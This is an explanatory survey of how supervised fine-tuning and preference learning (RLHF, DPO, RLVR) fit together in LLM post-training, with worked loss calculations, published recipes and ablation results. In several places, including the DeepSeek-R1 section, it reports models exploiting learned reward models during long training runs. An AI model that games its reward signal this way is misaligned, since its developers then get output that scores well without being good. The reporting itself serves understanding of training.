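# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning as Separate Training Stages, and the Missing Theory Between Them

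## The two training stages and the question between them

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers build it in two broad phases. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters so that it predicts each token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web, given the tokens before it. Post-training then turns the resulting *base model* into a usable assistant. The two oldest parts of post-training are *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of example answers, and *preference learning*, which trains the model on judgements that one answer is better than another.

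Developers almost always run SFT first. They justify this order mostly with experimental results, and no accepted theory predicts what the two stages do together. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) remark in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* that the field knows the link between the stages mainly through observation.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what post-training changes by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models had the fact but differed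 in how they answered. Heavier post-training also changes scores on hard reasoning tests, so Lambert rejects the general view that post-training changes only a model's manner.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The data for SFT are pairs of a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

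$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

An answer to which the model assigns probability 0.10 contributes a loss of 2.30 (with natural logarithms), and one at 0.50 contributes 0.69. This is the same loss as in pretraining, applied to different data. The main change is that developers mask the prompt, so the model is trained to produce answers but not to predict users' questions. They also use smaller batches and, typically, a learning rate ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

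Every term in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss raises the probability of a demonstrated answer. Nothing in the data marks an answer as bad, and other answers lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the two methods, groups SFT with behaviour cloning, the older practice of training an agent to copy an expert's recorded actions. SFT inherits a known weakness of behaviour cloning. Once the model strays from the situations in the demonstrations, it has had no training on how to continue, and errors compound.

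### Preferences, rewards and the KL penalty

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for the two stages. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then asked their labellers to rank between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each is a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

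To turn pairs into a training signal one needs some assumption about how judgements arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that a judge picks one answer over another with a probability that depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

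Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and direct preference optimization depends on this property.

Real preference pairs are noisy. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used an independent reward model to score five open preference datasets. In four of them, it scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They attribute this to defects in the data, which surely explain some of it. But the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so part of the reward model's disagreement with the labels may be the ordinary variation in judgement that Bradley-Terry already assumes.

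In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the pairs by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$. The reward model usually starts life as a copy of the SFT model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

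The first part is the expected reward of answers the model has just produced, which makes the training *on-policy*. (Training on answers from another source is *off-policy*.) The second part is the *KL penalty*. It is a constant $\beta$, chosen by the developer, times the average over the model's own answers of the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference model is a frozen copy, nearly always of the SFT model.

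Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on about 31,000 prompts using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The prompts needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers. They added the penalty to limit over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained hard against it will learn to produce answers that score well but read badly. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores reflect human judgement.

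One can write down exactly which distribution of answers maximises this objective. It is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.1 in reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by $e$, about 2.7. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference model almost as it was, while a very small one piles the probability onto the highest-scoring answers.

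Two developers with the same reward model and different SFT models are aiming at different final models, even if both optimise perfectly, because the formula depends on the SFT model. But the formula is equally valid for any reference model, including the base model, and it doesn't specify how to make a good one.

### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. They solved the formula for the reward instead:

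$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It is therefore the same constant for the chosen and the rejected answer, and under Bradley-Terry such constants drop out. What remains of the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the model to its reference, the *implicit reward*. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the language model directly:

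$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho_w - \log\rho_l]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the chosen answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer.

This is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, only the preference pairs and two copies of the model. The gradient pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order.

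RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but finite training runs can still produce different models. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods on a task with a known reward, in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier scored the results. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. A theory of the two training stages that covers only what each one optimises would likewise leave unexplained where training ends up.

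The DPO loss constrains the model only loosely, as a small calculation shows. The calculation uses $\beta = 0.1$ and one preference pair, with both answers at probability 0.10 under the reference model, and compares two possible results of training.

| | At the start | Chosen answer rises | Both answers fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
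| Chosen divided by rejected | 1 | 2.4 | 4 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.650 | 0.626 |
| SFT loss on the chosen answer | 2.30 | 2.12 | 2.53 |
| Probability left for all other answers | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

When the chosen answer's probability rises to 0.12 and the rejected one's falls to 0.05, the difference of log-ratios is $\log 1.2 - \log 0.5 = 0.875$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.0875, and the loss is about 0.650. When the probabilities fall to 0.08 and 0.02, the difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.2 = 1.386$ and the loss is about 0.626. The loss improves more in the second case, even though the chosen answer became less likely, because it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and that ratio grows whenever the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor than the chosen one's. The SFT loss on the same chosen answer gets worse in the second case, rising from 2.30 to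 2.53.

This happens in real training runs. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and show it in a very simple setting. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to give one-token answers to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. At its lowest point, the preferred token's probability had fallen by at least 0.21 and by as much as 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Variants such as "yes" were among the tokens that gained, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and forms of "Yes" became more likely.

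According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true rate of winning comparisons exceeds the rate that the current model implies. In principle, even a good answer can therefore become less likely if the model's implied rate is already too high. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the effect on test data as well as on the training pairs. In one account, called the squeezing effect, the lost probability collects on whichever answer was already most likely.

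Earlier work had partly attributed the drops to the SFT stage, but Razin and colleagues saw similar drops in base models that had skipped SFT, so SFT cannot be the whole cause. The drops do show that the effects of the two stages don't simply add up. A common practice is to run SFT on the chosen answers from the preference data and then DPO on the same pairs. DPO can then lower the probability of the same answers that SFT made more likely, even though the loss falls as expected in both stages.

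### Three questions

People who ask why post-training has this shape are usually asking one of three things, and the answers can come apart.

Asking why SFT is used at all means comparing the two-stage pipeline with taking the base model straight into preference learning. Asking why SFT comes first means comparing it with the same two stages in reverse order. Asking why the stages are separate means comparing it with joint training, a single run that adds the two losses or alternates between them. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the others. SFT might be indispensable and yet work just as well inside a joint run. Or the order might matter a great deal whenever the stages are separate, while joint training might remove the need to choose one.

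Lambert gives the standard textbook reason for calling SFT a prerequisite to RLHF. A base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with more questions about capitals, and most of the later pipeline, from collecting preference data onwards, cannot run without a model that has some ability to follow instructions. This is a sensible reason to have *some* instruction-following model before anyone collects comparisons. It is a weaker reason to require SFT for the model being trained, since the comparisons could come from another model or a public dataset. It also doesn't address whether an SFT term could stay in the loss during preference learning.

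The DPO derivation has a similar gap. It requires a reference model, and Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model where one exists. Their dialogue experiment had no SFT model, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open base model, on the chosen answers alone. They said this was to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown model that wrote the preference pairs. This justifies SFT only as a correction for mismatched data, so if the base model had written the pairs, there would be no reason under this argument to do SFT.

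The separation between the two stages was never quite strict. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made InstructGPT worse on some public benchmarks, and they reduced the damage by adding to the reinforcement-learning objective a term that raises the likelihood of pretraining text. The preference stage has therefore included a likelihood term since the recipe's early days, though it applied to pretraining text rather than example answers.

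A theory would have to answer each question. To explain the use of SFT, it would give a condition on the base model, the prompts and the preference data that could be checked before training and under which preference learning alone falls short. To explain the order, it would show why training on the same data with the stages reversed produces a worse model, or when it doesn't. The hardest requirement is to predict the final model from the examples, number of passes over them and learning rate chosen for the first stage.

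The first stage's loss on held-out data, the obvious candidate for such a prediction, was a poor predictor from the start. The InstructGPT team saw this loss begin to worsen after one pass over the demonstrations, but they trained for sixteen passes because the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving. They picked the SFT model by reward-model score.

Results after the second stage are no easier to predict. Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the same SFT data, then ran DPO on each of the five preference datasets with fixed training settings. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the code preference dataset raised Qwen's score by 1.6 points and Llama's by less than 0.1. Llama's scores changed much more on individual tests, rising almost 13 points on one coding test and falling almost 10 on a test of science questions. A theory might have predicted these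 results from the two SFT models, but no existing theory does. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues still listed a systematic comparison of the stages, especially a theoretical one, as missing.

### Evidence from verifiable rewards

Much of the recent research on what SFT contributes studies it as a stage before *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), rather than before preference learning. In RLVR, an automatic check scores the model's answers by whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. The Tülu 3 project introduced the name in autumn 2024, and according to Lambert, most of the innovation in post-training since then has gone into RLVR and reasoning. No human or model compares answers in RLVR, so it is not preference learning, and its results apply to preference learning only by analogy.

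Jiang and colleagues use "RL" to mean training a model on answers it has newly generated, using a reward that is either specified or learned from data. This includes both RLHF and RLVR but excludes methods such as DPO that train on a fixed set of preference pairs. A claim about "SFT versus RL" may therefore rest entirely on mathematics problems.

The analogy between RLVR and RLHF is better for some claims than for others. An RLVR run that keeps the KL penalty has the same objective as RLHF with a different reward $r$. If the check returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Conclusions that depend only on this form also apply to RLHF. For example, the final RLVR model inherits its proportions among correct answers from the starting model, and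 the same holds in RLHF among answers of equal reward.

Claims about reward quality transfer poorly between RLHF and training on checkable answers. A check for a correct number can be exploited, but it isn't a model fitted to human preferences, so over-optimising against it may differ from the over-optimisation that the KL penalty guards against in RLHF. The tasks also differ, since most questions of tone or helpfulness have no answer key.

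The difference between RLVR and DPO is even larger. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares SFT and DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others the model gave to the same prompt. Under GRPO, unlike SFT or DPO, the training answers change at every iteration and the effective learning rate varies from token to token. Researchers also know less about on-policy reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) notes that how SFT and off-policy preference methods shift a model's probabilities has been widely studied, but that researchers have only recently begun to study this for on-policy reinforcement learning.

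In RLVR, as in RLHF, a good answer can earn reward only if the model happens to produce it, so an SFT stage can help by making good answers more likely. In DPO, the chosen answer is already in the data, whether or not the model would ever have written it. An RLVR experiment in which training fails without SFT is therefore fair evidence that RLHF needs SFT, but rather poor evidence that DPO does. Anyone who cites such an experiment in an argument about preference learning should say which kind of second stage it used.

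## What published training recipes do, and the reasons they give

Some of OpenAI's first experiments with human preferences on language models skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. They added "TL;DR:" after each text, a cue that web users usually follow with a summary, and paid labellers to pick the best of four continuations. They fitted a reward model to about 60,000 of these choices and ran reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, with a KL penalty for diverging from it.

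They also trained a model in the way that later became standard, with SFT on human-written summaries before the reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the summary from the model without SFT for 80% of the Reddit posts and 74% of the news articles. The model with SFT scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary.

The model trained without SFT learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model that started from SFT. Copying kept its summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 11 of 30 from the other model, which paraphrased and often got names wrong. But labellers also preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written Reddit summaries 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected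 that labellers were mainly checking for copying, because it is quick to check. SFT therefore changed what the second stage produced, but the labels were too poor to show which model was better.

The same paper makes an early case for separating stages, though the stages are reward-model training and reinforcement learning. The team had run labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning together in one system. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and bad labels often entered the training data before anyone noticed. They recommended working in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the language model trains.

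### The supervised start becomes standard

A year later, several of the same researchers made SFT the fixed starting point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned models of up to 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries before collecting comparisons. They used the supervised models to write the first summaries for labellers to compare, to initialise both the reward model and the model trained against it, and as a baseline.

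The KL penalty now measured distance from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep answers varied and within the range where the reward model was accurate. The second purpose links the two stages closely. If the comparisons come largely from the supervised model, the reward model is most reliable near that model's output, so the supervised model is a natural reference point for the penalty.

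"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" gives a more developed argument for adding a preference stage than for starting with SFT. The SFT loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and it rewards imitating bad demonstrations as well as good ones. The results supported the argument for a preference stage. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

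InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to many kinds of request. Its supervised stage gave the preference stage much of its data as well as its starting point. Customers rarely sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3 models, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to write the first prompts. They then trained early InstructGPT models on demonstrations alone and let customers try them on a public test page, which supplied most of the prompts for later training. SFT models also wrote most of the answers that labellers ranked.

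Labellers ranked InstructGPT, the model trained with reinforcement learning, highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and plain GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The main baselines didn't include a GPT-3 trained on preferences without demonstrations, so the influential InstructGPT paper doesn't test whether the two-stage recipe needs its first stage.

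### Open recipes of 2024 and 2025

Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, each with SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The developers preferred DPO to proximal policy optimization (PPO) because it took less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. They also added a small SFT term on the chosen answers to the DPO loss, partly to stop those answers from becoming less likely.

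The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 (2024) runs SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The institute added RLVR for skills with checkable answers. Its later fully open model, OLMo 3 (2025), keeps this order. The OLMo 3 paper reports that preference pairs still improved the model when more SFT on a stronger model's answers did not.

Experiments by Djuhera and colleagues indicate how much DPO, the middle stage of such a recipe, adds. With Tülu data for both SFT and DPO, DPO raised the average benchmark score from 50.1 to 54.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.6 to 59.6 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's score on a test of following explicit instructions rose from 72.5 to 80.4, and its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 12.1 to 22.7. These gains are sizeable for a stage that people often describe as a matter of tone. Both models had already been through SFT,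 so the results don't show what DPO would do for a base model.

### Reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The main exception to the usual order is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning with no SFT stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover, because people tend to leave out the steps where they check and reconsider their work.

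The developers trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), using 16 answers to each question. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and the required layout, both checked by simple rules. A short template described a conversation in which an assistant reasons first and then answers. So R1-Zero got some help with format from the template and the layout reward instead of from examples, much as "TL;DR:" had helped GPT-2.

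Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives.

R1-Zero is strong evidence that RLVR can start from this base model, but it does not prove that SFT is dispensable in general. The base model had already seen something like demonstrations, because its pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as many web pages with answers generated by OpenAI models, which DeepSeek-AI says it did not add on purpose. The rewards were also entirely verifiable. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them in long runs. R1-Zero is therefore only indirect evidence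 about learning from preferences.

R1-Zero also made a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did badly at writing and at general questions. For the released model, R1, the developers put SFT back, twice. They began with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, known as cold-start data, and followed this with reinforcement learning on reasoning. Then came a second round of SFT, on both reasoning and general tasks, and a final round of reinforcement learning with mixed rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for each step, in percent:

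| | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad 2024 | Explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no SFT | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after reasoning RL | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after second SFT | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after final RL | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

After SFT on a few thousand cold-start examples, the model scored 71.7 on instruction following, against 46.6 for R1-Zero. The first round of reinforcement learning barely changed that score but improved mathematics a lot. These results fit the common view that SFT supplies form and reinforcement learning supplies skill, but both methods helped with open-ended requests. On those, the model scored 77.0 after the cold-start examples, against 53.6 for R1-Zero, and the final reinforcement learning, which included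 preference-based rewards, raised the score from 75.6 to 92.3.

The final R1 scored more than nine points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. It also scored lower on a test of graduate-level science, at 71.5 against 75.8. The SFT stages may have restricted the model's reasoning, as the developers had feared. This comparison can't establish that, because R1 also trained on a broader mix of tasks and received a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered accuracy in the developers' own tests.

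This recipe uses little preference learning. The developers trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and another for safety on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against them led the model to exploit the reward model. For tasks without a reliable reward, they kept the reinforcement learning short and relied on SFT with human-annotated examples to make up for the missing reward.

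### Recipes of 2026

Recent open-weight models mostly keep SFT first and change the later stages. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT, then separate reinforcement learning runs that produce specialist models, then a final stage that combines them. The specialists cover search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Xiaomi says it chose this approach because training that improved one skill tended to damage others, which the developers call a see-saw effect.

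*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) follows a similar plan. Each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then GRPO, and more than ten of them serve as teachers for a single student. The method is *on-policy distillation*. The student writes an answer, the teachers assign their own probabilities to its tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards theirs. With $N$ teachers $\pi_{E_i}$ and weights $w_i$, the loss is

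$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big]$$

Each term has the same form as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but with a teacher in place of the reference model. There is no separate reward, so the divergence is the whole objective. The developers say this method avoids the performance losses that often result from averaging the specialists' parameters or training a single model on all the rewards at once.

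This kind of distillation makes the order of the stages less clear, because the student imitates, as in SFT, but trains on its own answers, as in RLHF. The specialists go through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, but the student gets much of its skill from specialists that have already completed both stages.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) calls SFT followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation the "standard paradigm". The developers say they made no substantial changes to the training algorithms and focused on generating data, tasks and environments.

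The supervised stage has also grown. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much larger SFT run, which produced a smaller model that Xiaomi released alongside its newest flagship as a starting point for other people's reinforcement learning. Xiaomi fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an existing open model, on 77.4 billion tokens of data generated by MiMo models, of which 27.2 billion counted towards the SFT loss. It also used the resulting model as the common starting point for its own reinforcement learning experiments, reasoning that such training needs a strong base of task-solving ability. An argument about whether a few thousand demonstrations are necessary may not carry over to billions of tokens from a stronger model.

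| Model | Stages, in order | Is preference learning a separate stage? | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | SFT, reward model, PPO | Yes | Follows the earlier work on summaries |
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT then DPO, in six rounds | Yes | DPO cheaper and better than PPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | RLVR added for checkable skills |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Yes | DPO helped where more SFT did not |
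| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | No, part of the final RL | Readability, and tasks without a reliable check |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | SFT, RL by domain, distillation | None named | Gains in one skill harmed others |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Fine-tuning and RL by domain, distillation | None named | Avoids losses from merging or mixed RL |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | SFT, RL, distillation | None named | Established practice |

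These models still start with supervised fine-tuning, but some no longer have a separate preference-learning stage. In the DeepSeek and Xiaomi recipes, SFT is now usually followed by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task, and satisfying human preferences is at most one of them. The Tülu and OLMo recipes keep a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, so the older question of why SFT and preference learning are separate stages still applies to them.

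### What kind of reason each one is

The simplest reason for having two stages is that the data come in two formats. A demonstration has one answer and a comparison has at least two, so they need different losses. This holds for every recipe in the table, but it doesn't explain why the stages are separate runs, since one run can combine several losses. InstructGPT adds a pretraining term to its RL objective, and Meta adds an SFT term to DPO.

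Cost may be another engineering reason to start with SFT. The model doesn't have to generate answers during SFT, whereas R1-Zero generated 512 per step during reinforcement learning, or about 5.3 million over the run, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. A developer who can get the model part of the way with a few thousand examples therefore has a reason to do so. But human demonstrations are expensive too, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists the smaller need for annotation as an advantage of reinforcement learning. Whether SFT saves money depends on the price of examples, which has fallen now that other models can write them, and a saving wouldn't show that the cheaper method produces the same model.

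In 2020 and 2022, the need for usable answers to compare was practical, because labellers can't say much about two answers that both ignore the question. Even then the need depended on the task. Ziegler and colleagues got comparisons for summarization from a pretrained model prompted only with "TL;DR:", but no cue works as well for all open-ended requests. DeepSeek-AI took the comparisons for R1's helpfulness data from another assistant. The model in training still has to find good answers itself, and the argument that it needs supervised fine-tuning first to do so is a theoretical claim about the starting model.

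Another reason for running SFT first, partly theoretical, is that preference learning requires a reference model, though the formulas accept any model in that role. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model for their summaries. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, it replaced the reference every 400 steps with the latest version of the model. The point Stiennon and colleagues made about staying where the reward model is accurate does favour an SFT reference, and one could test it by changing the source of the comparisons. It is a much weaker reason when a rule computes the reward.

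Dividing the work between teams would explain a good deal about why the stages are separate, since two groups can improve two datasets without waiting for each other. None of the reasons given in these recipes is exactly this one. The closest is the complaint by Ziegler and colleagues about debugging a system in which everything ran at once. *DeepSeek-R1* describes separate teams, but they divided the work by subject, with groups for code, mathematics and other reasoning. The specialist models of 2026 also suit a division by subject. If team structure matters, it seems to favour splitting the work by skill at least as much as by type of loss.

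Xiaomi and DeepSeek-AI both report that training on many skills together lowers performance (the see-saw effect), and both designed their recipes to avoid this. They give this observation as a reason to train domains separately, but it doesn't imply that SFT must come before reinforcement learning within a domain. OLMo 3 also observed that DPO helped after SFT had stopped helping, which is more directly relevant to why a second stage is useful.

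Finally, many accounts say that the stages teach different things. This is a theoretical claim, but it is usually made without a theory to support it, and the versions conflict. Jiang and colleagues describe SFT in RLHF as putting general knowledge into the model before reinforcement learning improves a particular ability. *DeepSeek-R1* describes conventional practice in nearly the opposite way, with SFT giving a task-specific baseline and reinforcement learning serving broader human aims. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says that SFT teaches form, preference learning teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgement. The R1 scores can be used to support all three descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions are too loose to predict much.

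### How far recipes can serve as evidence

A published recipe shows that a sequence of stages worked well enough to release, but rarely that another sequence would have done worse, because developers seldom report the runs they abandoned. Verma describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked". DeepSeek-AI took the unusual step of publishing R1-Zero alongside R1, but even these models differ in data, rewards and length of training as well as in the use of SFT.

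Improvement from one model to the next is also weak evidence that a training recipe is right. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash outperformed its predecessor with essentially the same sequence of stages, but it was also larger, had a new architecture and was trained on much more data. Results like this raise confidence in the recipe even though they don't test it.

The eight recipes that begin with SFT are also weaker evidence for that order than eight independent findings would be, because developers learn from one another. InstructGPT took its method from the two summarisation papers, which came from the same company and shared several authors with it. Djuhera and colleagues note that many open models use the same few preference datasets. Some developers now train on the output of other developers' models, and DeepSeek's pretraining data included such text unintentionally. A proper test would hold the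 data and the base model fixed and change only the stages, but most researchers who have tried this used much smaller models.

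## Experiments that drop a stage or change the order

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Several groups have ablated the two training stages by training the same base model with SFT alone, with preference learning alone, or with both in sequence. These experiments can show whether a stage helps for a given model, task and measure, but they are much weaker evidence about why, because removing a stage changes several things at once. For example, removing SFT from a pipeline that ends in DPO could lower the score because the model no longer sees the demonstrations, because it trains for fewer steps, or because the base model becomes the reference against which DPO measures its implicit reward.

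### Each stage alone and both in sequence

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) ran the full comparison on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The model had to decide whether two questions from Quora meant the same thing. They trained it on 283,011 pairs of questions and measured its accuracy on another 40,430. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct label and the rejected answer the wrong one.

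| Training | Passes over the data at the best result | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9 | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 7 | 89.46 |
| Short SFT, then DPO | 3 + 9 | 89.77 |
| Long SFT, then DPO | 9 + 5 | 90.05 |

The long sequence scored highest, but its lead of 0.18 points over SFT alone amounts to only about 73 of the 40,430 pairs. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they report results, so they treat the differences as descriptive only.

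DPO alone nearly matched SFT, and a little algebra explains why. The model has only two possible answers here. Let $z$ be the score it gives the correct label minus the score it gives the wrong one. The correct label then has probability $\sigma(z)$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is also $z$. Feng and Yang write the DPO loss without a reference model, so the two losses are

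$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

With $\beta = 1$ the two losses would be identical. At the value used, 0.2, both still push $z$ upwards on every example and differ only in the size of the gradient. "DPO only" is therefore ordinary supervised classification with a rescaled loss, and its success is almost no evidence about whether a model that writes free text can skip SFT.

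The sequence also had five more passes of training than SFT alone. SFT had stopped improving by its tenth pass, so more passes at the same learning rate would probably not have closed the gap. But DPO ran at a lower learning rate, and a few extra passes of SFT at that rate might have done just as well. Without that control, the experiment can't show that the preference loss caused the gain.

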